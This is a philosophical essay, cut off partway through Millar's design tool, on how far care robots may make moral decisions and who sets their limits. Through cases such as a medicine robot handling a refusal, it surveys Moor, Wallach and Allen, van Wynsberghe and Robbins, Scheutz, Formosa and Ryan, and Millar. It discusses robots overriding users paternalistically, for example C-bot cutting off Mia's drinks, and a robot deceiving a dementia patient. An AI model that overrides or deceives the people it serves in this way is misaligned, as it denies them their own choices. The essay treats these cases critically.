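# Restricting the Moral Autonomy of Social Robots: What They May Decide and Who Should Set the Limits

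## Moral decisions that social robots face and what it means to restrict them

A social robot is a robot with a body that interacts with people through speech, gesture or touch as part of its job. Examples include Paro, which looks like a baby seal, and the humanoid robots NAO and Pepper. *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023) describes social robots in education, in health care and even in religious ceremonies. Most of what a robot does in these places raises no moral question, but sometimes it has to make a moral decision. A moral decision is a choice between actions that affect someone's welfare, rights or freedom, where technical facts alone do not settle which action to take. A robot's moral autonomy is the range of moral decisions it makes without a person's input at the time. A limit is any restriction on what it may decide alone, whether a rule, a setting, a place of use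 or a required human approval.

### The resident who refuses her medicine

A care robot brings a pill to an older care home resident who is of sound mind, and she refuses to take it. The robot can accept her refusal, remind her later, or tell a nurse.

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson programmed a Nao robot of roughly this kind and described it in *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010). It brings the patient her medicine, talks with her, and emails an overseer when necessary. The Andersons gave it three duties to balance: to ensure that the patient benefits from the medicine, to prevent harm from missing it, and to respect her autonomy, meaning her right to decide about her own treatment. The robot can violate her autonomy merely by reminding her too often or notifying the overseer too soon. Notifying the overseer also puts her privacy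 at stake, since the message passes on something she may have wanted to keep to herself.

An instruction to "be safe" does not determine which of the three actions the robot should take. In the ordinary engineering sense, a care robot is safe if it never knocks anyone over or catches fire, and it can meet that standard whichever action it takes. If safety instead means protecting the resident's health, the robot should report every refusal at once, and she can no longer skip even a vitamin pill without the nurse hearing about it. Medical knowledge can establish how much harm a missed dose can do, but how much harm would justify overriding her is a moral question.

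Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) argue in *Why Machine Ethics?* that acceptable behaviour for complex machines has to mean more than product safety. Nobody blames a toaster that catches fire, and perhaps nobody should blame a robot that does harm unknowingly, but the blamelessness of complex machines does little to protect the people they might hurt. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, objects that researchers too readily call robot behaviour "ethical" when it is mostly a matter of safety. Her objection does not apply to the case of the refused medicine, because two people who agree on every fact about the drug can still disagree about what the robot should do.

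The Andersons used machine learning to extract a principle from cases in which people had already judged what was right. Sharkey reports that one of their earlier programs produced the principle that a health-care worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either some harm or a severe loss of benefit. The principle they describe for the Nao robot drops the condition about autonomy, so the robot should challenge the patient whenever accepting her refusal would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect her welfare. Under the earlier principle, a health-care worker should accept a clear-headed resident's refusal, whereas under the later one the robot should still challenge it if enough is at stake. A sensible person could defend either principle and consider it safe.

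Several people influence what the robot does next, even if none of them are present. The designer means the people and companies that build the robot and its software, including the supplier of any model inside it. For the Andersons' robot, the term covers Aldebaran Robotics, the French firm that developed the Nao, and the Andersons themselves, who supplied the principle. Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), observes that the values in a robot are largely those of its engineers or of the companies that employ them.

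The operator is the organisation or household that deploys the robot and controls its settings, in this case the care home. The robot's overseer, typically a physician, enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to occur, and similar figures for the benefit. The robot uses these to calculate when to remind and when to notify.

The user is the person the robot serves or deals with, here the resident. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) describes scenarios in which the buyer of a care robot is the patient, the doctor or hospital, or a worried relative. In a private home, a woman who buys the robot for herself is both operator and user. If her daughter buys it to monitor her, the daughter is the operator and may want every refusal reported, while the mother may want none reported.

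Outside medicine, Sharkey also considers a robot teacher or classroom assistant that has to decide which behaviour by children is acceptable and which deserves punishment. A microphone can detect that a girl shouted, but whether she deserves a reprimand depends on what the boy behind her did first, whether the robot allowed the same behaviour yesterday, and how much quiet the rest of the class can fairly expect.

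A robot vacuum cleaner that comes across a ladybird on the carpet either runs over it or doesn't. The vacuum cleaner is not a social robot, since its job doesn't involve dealing with people, and its artificial intelligence is very limited; it detects furniture and steers around it. Whether it faces a moral decision depends on whether an insect's welfare matters, which no sensor can measure. An ordinary model cannot tell a ladybird from a crumb, so its designer has in effect already decided that the insect's welfare doesn't matter, probably without noticing.

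### Three senses of autonomy

The word "autonomy" has two senses when applied to the robot and a third when applied to the resident, and the three are easy to confuse.

Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it works without remote control. *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (Formosa, 2021) adopts a definition of machine autonomy as the ability to follow a complex algorithm in response to the environment, without real-time human input. This autonomy comes in degrees, and a robot vacuum cleaner has a fair amount of it.

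Moral autonomy is narrower than machine autonomy because it covers only moral decisions. A care robot could move through the corridors all day without anyone steering it and still refer every refusal of medicine to the nurse on duty. It would have a great deal of machine autonomy but no moral autonomy about medicine. Neither term implies that the robot is conscious or has free will.

Human autonomy is self-government. According to the accounts Formosa surveys, a person has it when she can reflect critically on her values, those values are her own rather than the product of manipulation or coercion, and she has a decent range of options that she can pursue without excessive oversight. Other people also ought to respect her autonomy, so treating a competent adult against her will needs extra justification.

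Restricting a robot is different from restricting a person. A nurse may wrong a competent resident by stopping her from making decisions about her own medicine. Formosa holds that we owe no such respect to machines, because people are moral agents and machines, at least for now, are not. Philosophers dispute whether a machine could ever become one. Nobody needs a robot's consent to restrict it, and the case for or against a limit depends on how it affects people.

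Restricting a robot's moral autonomy can reduce or increase the autonomy of the people it serves. Formosa thinks these effects are more varied than one common view suggests, in which humans gain whatever decisions the robot loses. The medicine case supports him. If the care home orders the robot to report every refusal, the robot loses some moral autonomy, and so does the resident, because the staff now watch a choice that she used to make in private. If the home instead forbids more than two reminders per dose, the robot again loses discretion, but the resident becomes freer.

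### Classifying the medicine robot

Two classifications from machine ethics, the field concerned with building moral decision-making into machines, help describe how much a given robot decides. The better known is from the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), which distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. The last column adds care-home counterparts for comparison.

| Kind of agent | What qualifies it | Moor's example | Care-home counterpart |
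|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences, intended or not | A watch that helps its owner arrive on time | A pillbox with an alarm |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its design has ethical considerations built in, typically safety or security | A cash machine that pays out the right sum and caps withdrawals | A dispenser that locks after one dose |
| Explicit ethical agent | It processes ethical information about a variety of situations and resolves conflicts between principles | A future relief robot that decides whom to help first after a disaster | A robot that weighs refusals, quarrels and calls for help as they arise |
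| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgments and has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human | The nurse |

The Andersons aimed to build an explicit ethical agent, and their robot has some claim to be one because it represents three duties and acts on the balance between them. If it had followed a fixed instruction to remind twice and then send an email, it would have been an implicit agent. But Moor expects explicit agents to handle a variety of situations, and this robot handles one, with a handful of options. Sharkey finds the scope of such demonstrations disappointing. She suggests that two other well-known research systems, whose builders describe them in ethical terms, may be implicit agents, like cash machines.

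Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, had already allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. The medicine robot seems to be an example, since it makes decisions the way an explicit agent does, but about a range of matters hardly wider than an implicit agent's. The scheme is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulation in light of the European Union's AI Act.

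Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen distinguish two kinds of machine morality by what designers can foresee. In *The Conscience Of The Machine* (2009), Wallach explains that a machine can be operationally moral to the extent that its designers can predict every situation it will meet and so build in the right response to each. Once they can no longer predict how it will behave with new inputs, it needs functional morality, meaning it must process moral considerations itself when it chooses what to do.

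The distinction between operational and functional morality rests on two scales: autonomy and ethical sensitivity, which is roughly how far a machine responds to morally relevant facts. Yale Scientific gives the examples of a hammer, which has neither, and a thermostat, which is sensitive to temperature and has the autonomy to turn on a furnace. Sharkey notes that the border between the two kinds of morality is not clear-cut.

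The Andersons' robot is just on the functional side of Wallach and Allen's line. It weighs moral considerations, but a physician supplies most of the facts and its designers could list nearly everything that might happen. If it followed a timetable instead of weighing those considerations, it would be operational. A robot that can talk freely with the resident about why she is refusing is much further into the functional side. She may say that the tablets make her sick, that her daughter is visiting and she wants a clear head, or that she no longer wants to live, and no designer can list everything she might say in advance. Wallach and Allen's line is the more useful one for setting limits because it bears on whether limits written beforehand can cover the robot's job.

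### Ways of restricting a robot

People may want to limit a robot even if it would decide well. In Moor's example, a robot may be competent to decide what a person should eat next, but she may still have good reason to prefer to decide for herself. A limit also does not remove the moral decision. If a robot has no way to tell a nurse about a resident's refusals, somebody has decided that it will not report them.

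The designer and the operator have five main ways of going about it.

1. Limit where the robot works. The home keeps it in the dayroom, fetching drinks and carrying messages, and nurses do the medicine round. It never meets a refusal. This also helps to keep it among situations that its designers foresaw.
2. Remove an action. The robot brings the tablet but has no channel to the nurse, or cannot issue a second reminder. Whatever its software computes, the option is missing.
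3. Attach a rule. All three actions remain, with conditions on them: no more than two reminders per dose, say, and always a message to the nurse when the resident refuses a heart drug.
4. Require approval. The robot proposes an action and waits. Formosa distinguishes designs with a human "in the loop", who must decide before the robot acts, from designs with a human "on the loop", who may decide but whose silence lets the robot go ahead. (With the human "out of the loop" there is no scope for input at all.) The difference matters on a night shift. If one nurse is covering forty residents and misses the message, the in-the-loop robot stands and waits, and the on-the-loop robot decides alone.
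5. Allow it to advise only. The robot reports that the resident has refused, adds that the risk is low and suggests asking again at noon. The nurse does everything else. Under an approval requirement the robot would carry out the action itself once she agreed.

Rules for robots are hard to write. The most famous attempt, Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics from his fiction of the 1940s, requires a robot never to harm a human or allow one to come to harm, then to obey orders, then to protect itself. Sharkey sees no simple way to turn these laws into code, since the robot would have to recognise harm and foresee all the consequences of its actions. Moor points out that a robot following the first law literally might interfere with any human plan that carries some risk, and Wallach adds that different people might give the robot conflicting orders.

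Restricting robots' moral decisions also has drawbacks. The Andersons warn in Scientific American that barring robots from every action that has an ethical aspect could rule out work that would greatly improve people's lives. Allen and colleagues ask whether a robot should defer to its human controllers when every option it can find might cause harm, and whether a robot that did so would be autonomous enough.

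A care home will usually want to combine several kinds of restriction. It might keep the robot off the dementia ward, cap reminders at two, limit the robot to advising when the drug is for the heart, and let it accept a resident's refusal of a vitamin pill without telling anyone.

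## Deciding whether the robot should make moral decisions at all

A care home that limits its robot to two medicine reminders has already assumed that the robot should decide something about medicine. It could instead give the robot no moral role, meaning no task in which the robot has to make a moral decision. A robot can work for years without such a role, even in places where moral decisions come up often.

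Philosophers and engineers mostly debate this question using the term "artificial moral agents", meaning machines that reason about what is right and act on the result. The Andersons' medicine robot is a small example. Much of the debate responds to one paper, *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, in which van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined the reasons machine ethicists give for building such agents and rejected all of them (they mention six but reply to seven). They aimed to shift the burden of proof to anyone who wants a robot to make moral decisions.

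### Working near moral decisions without making them

Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach have called artificial moral agents inevitable "in a weak sense". They argue that robots are moving into hospitals, care homes and armies, where lives are at stake, and will eventually have to make some of the moral decisions there. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that robots will work in such places but deny that the robots must therefore make moral decisions, because a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role in it.

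A therapy dog in a care home could hurt a frail resident, so its trainers make it as safe and reliable as they can, but nobody requires it to reason about ethics. Similarly, a program called Corti analyzes emergency calls for links between the caller's breathing and speech and the risk of a heart attack. The operator sees the result and decides what to do, so Corti has no moral role even though a life may depend on the call.

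The philosopher Fabio Fossa, in his section of *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), thinks Corti is too easy a case. Corti cannot send an ambulance, so it does only part of the job. If a person needs moral judgement to do a task, a machine that does the whole task takes on the moral role too, so a company can keep that role from the machine only by choosing not to automate the task completely.

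The medicine round example supports Fossa's position. A robot that carries tablets to the nurse is in the same position as the therapy dog, but one that visits the resident on its own has to respond when she refuses them, and leaving silently is a response. A fixed rule can spare the robot from working out what to do, but then whoever wrote the rule has decided in advance for every resident.

### The other reasons for building moral agents

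Some machine ethicists say that robots need moral reasoning so that they will not hurt people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines in other ways. They put guards on lawn mowers and sensors in lift doors, and people keep chainsaws out of daycare centres. Makers of a robot designed to prevent injuries should call it "safe" rather than "moral", because "moral" encourages users to believe that the robot cares about them.

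A related argument is that a robot needs what Wallach and Allen call functional morality if it is too complex for its designers to predict its behaviour. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people can restrict where the robot works. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, may be unable to predict its next move, but this worries nobody because it can only place stones on a board. This reply is the most important one for social robots, though also the most open to doubt.

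On public trust, they ask what exactly the public should trust. An algorithm would have to be open to scrutiny, designers would need a code of conduct, and a development process would need standards and certificates. None of these requires a robot that reasons morally. They also see a conflict between their opponents' claims that robots are becoming unpredictable and that we will trust them. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, defend artificial moral agents at length but largely abandon public trust as a reason for building them. They concede that moral reasoning might lower trust, for example if a care robot deceived a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine.

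The best-known example in the exchange, which concerns misuse, is an older woman who asks her robot for a fourth glass of wine. Bringing it would contribute to a choice that is bad for her health, but refusing would overrule her in her own home. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the case to show how unclear "misuse" is. They pair it with the case of a woman who has been drinking and has to flee a violent partner, but the breath-test lock in her car stops it from starting.

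Formosa and Ryan ask what a relative should do about the wine. They think it depends on how drunk she is, among other things, but that the relative should usually pour it, since we do not normally override people's choices for the sake of their health. So people face this difficulty too. However, their answer also weakens the case for a robot that reasons about wine, because a robot that always fetches the glass will usually be right, and moral reasoning would help only in unusual cases. The car supports their position better. The lock that traps the woman follows a fixed rule without any moral reasoning, and Formosa and Ryan doubt that this is better than a car that could take her situation into account.

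Some also hope that machines would be better at morality than people because they are impartial and never tire. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that "better" presupposes a standard, and that if a machine did discover moral truths unknown to us, we would have to accept them on faith. They also worry about moral deskilling, in which people lose moral skills they stop practising. Formosa and Ryan reply with the example of a self-driving car that must hit either a tree, killing its passenger, or a child. A human driver would act on instinct, but the car might have time to weigh moral considerations, which they argue would be an improvement whatever the ultimate nature of moral truth. They call it perverse to refuse better decisions just so that we can keep making worse ones.

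The car example applies poorly to a care home. When a resident refuses a tablet, the robot seldom has to decide within half a second, so its speed is of little benefit. Formosa and Ryan themselves advise caution about care robots, because care work exercises important moral skills and involves vulnerable people.

The last reason for building moral robots is that we would learn about morality in the process. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt this because emotion, circumstance and evolution shape how people make moral judgments, and ethical theory describes little of that. Formosa and Ryan think we would still learn something. They may well be right, but we could learn it in a laboratory, so the argument doesn't justify putting these robots in people's homes.

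### The proposed moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that policymakers should halt the sale of robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills", while academics continue to study them. In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, the roboticist Alan Winfield agrees that such robots are not inevitable but calls the halt premature. He writes that in 2019 the only machines that reasoned explicitly about ethics were a few laboratory prototypes, and nobody had begun to develop one for sale. If such machines became practical, he would want public consultation first and then stricter oversight than ordinary robots receive.

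The moratorium has two other weaknesses. It would protect buyers partly by taking a choice away from them, even from those who understand what the robot can do. If the danger is misleading advertising, regulators could restrict the advertising instead. And because the moratorium covers robots whose makers claim the machines reason ethically, a company could escape it by dropping that claim. Sharkey suggests that the Andersons' work might be better described as work on patient reminders. That description is probably more accurate, but adopting it would not change what the robot does when a resident refuses.

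### Keeping robots out and people responsible

Sharkey considers two responses to the poor state of robot morality as she found it in 2017. Developers can keep trying to build robots with some ethical ability, or people can keep robots out of situations and roles that require it. She sees some value in the first, mainly for what we can learn from it, but thinks the second is more responsible.

By her test, a job needs moral competence if the situation is ambiguous, depends on social context and has no single correct answer. A cash machine that pays out the right sum does not meet this test. A robot that minds children does, because it has to decide when to praise a child and when to stop one, and so might a robot bartender that has to decide whom to stop serving. She also distinguishes robots in social roles from software that gives medical advice based on information people have entered,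 because the robot has to interpret what is happening around it in real time from its own sensors.

Wallach suggests finding the limits of moral machines by building and testing them. Sharkey is unconvinced, because developers are more interested in showing what a robot does well than in finding out where it fails. She also argues that we can know it is a bad idea to leave children with a robot nanny for months without trying it.

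Part of her case rests on what robots could do when she wrote, and is now out of date. Robots can now talk fluently about a person's reasons and feelings, so an operator has to check how well a particular product follows social situations instead of assuming that it can't. Her other argument, which does not depend on what robots can do, is that whoever puts a robot into a morally sensitive job remains responsible for what happens there, and that talk of "ethical" robots makes this easier to forget.

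The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues, in van Wynsberghe and Robbins's summary, that because people will own robots, they will be responsible for what robots exist and what they can do. She thinks people should use that power to build robots that serve, "as slaves if you will", and that are deliberately not moral agents. Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller want responsibility to stay "tethered to humans". By Sharkey's account, they think people have to decide whether to treat a computer system as a moral agent, since no hidden fact settles whether it is one. Johnson and Miller describe a camp of scholars who think that treating it as one is dangerous, because it distances a machine from the people who build, own and use it.

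In an earlier paper, Johnson used the example of a landmine. It goes off when someone steps on it, perhaps long after the soldiers who laid it have left, but the soldiers and the mine's makers are still responsible. If engineers replaced it with a mine that assessed its surroundings before exploding, people would still have written the rules for the assessment. A care home could likewise argue that people wrote the rules for a robot that assesses a refusal before it emails the nurse.

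This is a good reason never to blame the robot but a weaker reason to deny it a moral role, because some of the people who most want to build moral machines agree that the machines shouldn't be blamed. In their part of Poulsen and colleagues' paper, the Andersons say that responsibility for a machine's unethical behaviour should fall on its designers and builders. Formosa and Ryan compare a robot's owner to a dog owner, who is responsible for the dog without fully controlling it. They think that law or convention can fill any responsibility gap, in which nobody seems to meet the usual conditions of blame for a harm.

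### Moral trouble without warning

The opposing case begins with the difficulty of keeping robots away from moral decisions. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz argues that any ordinary situation can turn into a moral one. He imagines a robot vacuum cleaner that starts up while a cat is sitting on it, causing the cat to sprain an ankle jumping off, and a baby doll robot that cries so convincingly that the toddler holding it starts crying too. Neither robot was built to make moral decisions. Their designers took precautions, but nobody can foresee every use people will find for a robot, and a robot that doesn't detect that it has done harm cannot learn to avoid it.

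Scheutz also explains why a list of forbidden actions will not solve the problem. Suppose a robot follows the rule "in this situation, do A", and A turns out to be wrong. Its designer puts A on a list of forbidden actions and has the robot check the list before acting. The robot now stands still, which may be just as bad, so the designer forbids that too and tells the robot to take the best remaining action. Eventually the robot meets a situation in which every option is forbidden, and the rule gives no answer.

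The designer could then let the robot choose the option with the highest utility, a number for how well each outcome serves the robot's goals. But this number may leave out moral harm. For example, a robot trying to save energy might call for help and wait when it could have carried an injured man to hospital. To include moral harm in the calculation, the designer would have to decide how much energy a man's life is worth, and some rights arguably should not be weighed this way at all.

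His most relevant example is a care robot in the home of a patient who can hardly move. The robot must consult a remote supervisor before it gives any medication. One morning the patient is in terrible pain and asks for a painkiller, which would be harmless in this case. The connection is down, so the robot must either break its rule or let the patient suffer needlessly.

The example is less decisive than it looks. Connections often fail, so the designers should have expected this failure, and the supervisor could have left an instruction allowing one ordinary dose if nobody answered. The robot would then be following a rule that a person had decided on. Scheutz's broader point still holds, since situations will arise for which nobody left an instruction. He accepts that banning autonomous robots would also prevent the harm, but dismisses a ban as unrealistic.

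The psychologist Bertram Malle, writing with Scheutz, divides the moral competence a robot would need into five elements. The first two are a system of norms and a moral vocabulary. The third is moral cognition, which means noticing and judging violations of norms, perhaps with some display of feeling. The last two are the ability to make moral decisions and act on them, and the ability to communicate about them, for instance by justifying what it did. In their example, Sharon walks out of a shop with a T-shirt she hasn't paid for. She may have stolen it on purpose because she was homeless and needed a shirt, or she may have forgotten to take it off after trying it on. A competent robot would have to judge the two cases differently.

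Malle and Scheutz think a robot can have some of these elements without the others, and that handling norms is within reach of AI, especially in a manageable setting such as home care for older people. This blurs the choice between building a moral agent and building a merely safe machine. A robot could recognise that a refusal raises a moral question and explain the question to a nurse without having the power to settle it. A robot that has to leave moral decisions to people may badly need this competence, because it has to notice when such a decision arises.

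### When safety is not enough

Formosa and Ryan do not want every machine to be a moral agent. A toaster needs only to be safe. They name three kinds of case in which safety may not be enough:

- Doing nothing allows harm, as when someone has fallen into a river. A safe robot won't push anyone in, but it won't pull anyone out either.
- The robot has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robot triage nurse would with too little medicine to go round.
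- Safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's freedom to refuse her medicine.

They add that even in these cases, a robot needs to make the decision only if leaving it to a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or for some other reason unnecessary or inappropriate. The first two can be checked, but "too inefficient" could be used to justify almost anything. For example, a care home that has cut its night staff to one nurse will find it inefficient to wake her, even though its own staffing cut caused the inefficiency.

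Adam Poulsen, first author on the reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, offers a middle position he calls limited moral freedom. A robot may make moral decisions only within scenarios its designers have fixed in advance, and safety always comes first. In his example, an autonomous wheelchair can let an impatient patient take over the steering, because independence matters to her, but it locks the controls if she is about to hit someone. He would not give a surgical robot even this much freedom, because ethical decisions during an operation could injure the patient.

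Poulsen would allow robots to make moral decisions in care because good care differs from person to person and depends on decisions made on the spot, and there are too few carers to make them all. He argues that residents would be better off even with a therapy dog that could understand their values and act on them. Perhaps they would, but his argument supports only robots that have this ability, and the ones an operator can buy may not.

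In the same paper, the Andersons say they would keep people in charge of some decisions, such as those where there is no agreement on what is right. Ryan Tonkens, a critic of the whole field, concludes from such disagreement that nobody can settle which ethical theory to program. Formosa and Ryan answer that people have to act even though they disagree about ethics, and that they agree about more than Tonkens suggests.

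### Whether a machine could be a moral agent

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, reject building such agents on different grounds. For Aristotle, an action is voluntary if it originates in the agent and the agent knows what he is doing, and we praise or blame moral agents for their voluntary actions. A machine gets its goal from an algorithm that people designed. It can select the means, but it has no desires and does not understand its purpose, so nothing it does is voluntary. Sison and Redín classify it under *poiesis*, the making of things, where we judge whether a tool works well, rather than *praxis*, action that makes someone a good or bad person.

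They also answer Formosa and Ryan's three cases. In the river case, people can put up safety features or send a robot designed for rescue. The other two cases arise only if people allow them to. A robot triage nurse, for example, works alone only because someone chose to let it, and a legislature can forbid companies to take humans out of the decision-making.

An operator can accept everything Sison and Redín say about voluntary action and still have a medicine robot that emails the nurse after some refusals and not after others. Whether we call that moral agency or sorting, the resident's privacy depends on which refusals the robot reports. Their reply to the three cases is more useful, because it directs attention to the person who sent the robot into the room alone. But residents will refuse tablets on any medicine round, and a law can't prevent that; it can only determine who deals with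 the refusals.

A sufficiently autonomous robot might even have a claim on us. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, uses "autonomous" in a demanding sense. A machine is an autonomous agent if we can reasonably explain its behaviour by the reasons it gives, as well as by its circuits and code. In his example, a household robot neglects the dishes and, when asked why, says that its joints are rusting and the mechanic told it to stay away from water. If its owner can routinely deal with it in this way, she can reasonably regard it as an agent.

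Hooker follows Kant in arguing that acting for reasons commits an agent to accepting the same reasons from everyone, so fully autonomous action is ethical. On this view, we would owe a fully autonomous machine respect for its autonomy. Its owner should not throw it out because she wants a newer model, or lock it in a closet against its will while she is on holiday. She may still use force to stop it from doing wrong, as long as she prevents nothing else. For example, she may lock it in the closet if all it would otherwise do is destroy the furniture.

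Formosa and Ryan think that a machine with consciousness, intentionality and free will would seem to deserve rights similar to ours, whereas Hooker asks only that it act for reasons. His view would complicate limiting robots, because someone who blocked a robot's ethical plan would wrong the robot. It is less clear that the principle covers a limit the designer builds in from the start, since the robot may then never form a plan for the limit to block. The theory also depends heavily on the meaning of "reasonably". A robot that talks well can easily produce reasons, but its owner would need some ground for thinking that they explain what it did.

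The medicine robot has only three duties and a handful of options, so it falls far short of Hooker's standard. Formosa and Ryan likewise think that basic machines whose moral abilities cover a single domain have no important moral status. A company planning a more ambitious robot may have reason, given Hooker's argument, to follow Bryson's advice and not build a machine to which it would owe anything.

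### A general-purpose robot at home

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins disagree with their critics largely about whether people can restrict a robot's place of use tightly enough. If they can, designers can foresee the moral decisions the robot will face and deal with them in advance. Robbins later developed this idea and called it envelopment. As Formosa and Ryan explain it, engineers have enveloped a machine when they know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a box, whereas a humanoid robot at the sink might hit someone with a plate.

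Formosa and Ryan object that some machines are useful only outside a controlled environment. Enveloping a self-driving car would mean confining it to special zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. An animal could still get into these zones, and everyone outside them would still face human drivers, who are more dangerous. Formosa and Ryan say that care robots and companion robots raise similar problems, but they work through only the car example.

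A robot that takes spoken requests in an old woman's flat is a harder test than either. The flat is small and the designer may know its exact floor plan, but neither fact limits what she can ask for. In one evening she might ask for a fourth glass of wine, ask the robot to read out a hospital letter but skip any bad news, and ask it to tell her daughter that she has eaten when she hasn't. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues mention robots that uphold the dignity of older people and robots that guide children's development among those whose decisions have moral implications. This robot may do both jobs when the grandchildren visit.

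Restricting where a robot of this kind operates is not enough. AlphaGo was easy to contain mainly because the rules of Go limit what it can do, rather than because it plays on a board. For a home robot, the designer would have to restrict the requests it accepts and the actions it can take. It might only fetch things from the kitchen, carry laundry and telephone three people. She could still ask for the wine, but someone could decide beforehand that the robot always fetches what she asks for. That rule would be wrong on the night when she is already unsteady and about to take the stairs. Many households might accept that risk to have a robot that doesn't supervise anyone's drinking.

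People buy a general-purpose robot because it will do things that are not on a list. Fossa concludes that a robot that froze whenever a request called for moral evaluation would lose much of its appeal. He also thinks it naive to expect companies to make such design choices on purely moral grounds. His co-author Erica Neely, who has even more general machines in mind, doubts that having a person step in at every interaction would be practical or even desirable. She has a point about desirability, since a woman who wants a glass of wine may prefer the robot's judgement to a phone call to her daughter.

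For open-ended home robots, then, the critics have the stronger argument about place, but that does not prove that the robot should make moral decisions. The company can sell it with a shorter list of actions, arrange for a person to be reachable, allow it a few moral decisions on Poulsen's terms, or wait. Which option is best depends partly on how often such a robot would face a moral decision that nobody had foreseen. Neither van Wynsberghe and Robbins nor Formosa and Ryan count such cases, and their examples cannot show how common they are.

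### Questions for one product

An operator can decide about a single robot without settling the general dispute. The decision depends mostly on five questions, and the medicine robot shows how the answers can differ within one job.

1. **Would a person need moral judgement to do this task?** Bringing the tablet takes none, beyond ordinary care. Responding to a refusal does, because the resident's health, freedom and privacy pull in different directions. If the robot only brings the tablet and a nurse hands it over, the operator can stop here.
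2. **Can people answer the moral part in advance, and live with the answer when it is wrong?** For a vitamin pill they can, since the worst likely result is a missed vitamin. For a heart drug the home might choose to report every refusal. Her reasons for refusing are too varied to cover in advance.
3. **Can a person decide in time?** A nurse on the corridor usually can. In a private home the overseer may be a physician who reads the message the next morning, which is soon enough for some drugs and not for others. If the only obstacle is that the operator has too few staff, that is a reason to look at the staffing before giving the robot the decision.
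4. **Would the robot's own judgement serve the resident better than a fixed rule?** The Andersons' robot can take account of how much harm a missed dose would do and how soon, so it might leave her in peace for longer than a rule that sends an email after the second refusal. The operator should ask for evidence that it does so with people like her. A demonstration on the designer's chosen cases is not enough, for the reason Sharkey gives.
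5. **Who has agreed to answer for the decision?** Someone should be able to name the physician who entered the figures, the manager who approved the settings and the company that supplied the principle. If they each point to the robot, it should not have the role.

In a care home with a nurse on duty, the answers favour giving the robot no moral role. It brings the medication, follows a rule for each drug and leaves all other decisions to the nurse. In a private home where help is hours away, there is a reasonable case for letting the robot decide when to remind the resident and when to notify someone, but only for drugs whose risks the physician has entered. In either home, if the resident says she is refusing her medication because she no longer wants to live, the robot should get help from a person.

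## Choosing who sets the limits

A care home that lets its robot decide when to remind a resident about her medicine still has to limit that decision. Someone must decide how many reminders are too many, which refusals to report to the nurse, and whether to tell the resident's daughter about them too. The designer, the operator, the user, professional experts and the general public each have some claim to set these limits.

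### What designers may decide for a user

The designer knows the robot best. Its engineers may know that the robot mishears soft voices or can't tell a swallowed tablet from one tucked into a cheek, which a nurse would learn only by accident. They can also test a limit before any robot leaves the factory, which few care homes could do.

The philosopher Jason Millar argues in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* (2016) that this knowledge gives designers less authority than they tend to assume. In one of his imaginary examples, Mia, a 43-year-old alcoholic who lives alone, has broken her pelvis and an arm. She rents a robot carer called C-bot so that she can leave hospital early. Within a week she is asking it for more and more alcohol, until it calculates that she has passed the limit in its safety profile and tells her that it has cut her off. Millar supposes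 that the company set the limit to avoid liability. He finds this very reasonable from the company's side, but it means Mia can no longer drink as she normally does in her own home.

Millar calls decisions like Mia's hard cases, a term he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard case, each option is better in some respects, and there seems to be no truth about which is better overall. Another of his examples is a driverless car that must either hit a child who has fallen at the mouth of a tunnel or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. If such a case has no right answer, engineers cannot find one through skill, and a designer who picks an answer is imposing a preference.

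Medicine has faced the same question of who should decide. Well into the twentieth century, doctors commonly made end-of-life decisions for their patients. The profession has since rejected this as paternalism, in which one person decides what is best for another. In The Conversation, Millar compares the car's passenger to a cancer patient, who decides for herself whether to have chemotherapy. He concludes that a designer may not use a robot to make people's hard decisions without asking them, just as a doctor may not make a patient's hard decisions without asking her.

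He allows designers to make some decisions on a user's behalf. Once a patient in intensive care agrees to a course of treatment, her nurse chooses among the drugs it calls for without asking about each one. By the same reasoning, a resident who has agreed to reminders doesn't have to approve every one.

Millar also cites a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, a group that surveys people online about robots. When the poll described the tunnel case, 77% of participants denied that engineers had the moral authority to decide what the car does, and they split almost evenly over whether passengers or lawmakers should decide instead. Millar's argument doesn't depend on this result. He writes that even if 99% of users wanted the car to hit the child, designers would not gain the authority to build in that choice.

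### Millar's evaluation tool

Millar drafted a twelve-section form to help designers notice when they are overstepping. He wanted designers using the form to scrutinize features more closely where they could do more harm, to start from the user's experience, and to accept that people relate to robots somewhat as they relate to people. He also wanted the form to apply the profession's code of ethics and help design teams separate acceptable features from unacceptable ones.

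The team describes the robot, one user's experience and the feature that caused the trouble. It then writes down its own interests, the harms and benefits to the user, and what other people want. Next it names the human relationship that the robot's job most resembles and the customs of that relationship. Finally it chooses among four general responses:

1. Tell the user little, and let designers, experts or policymakers decide how the feature behaves.
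2. Tell her in detail how it behaves, but still decide for her.
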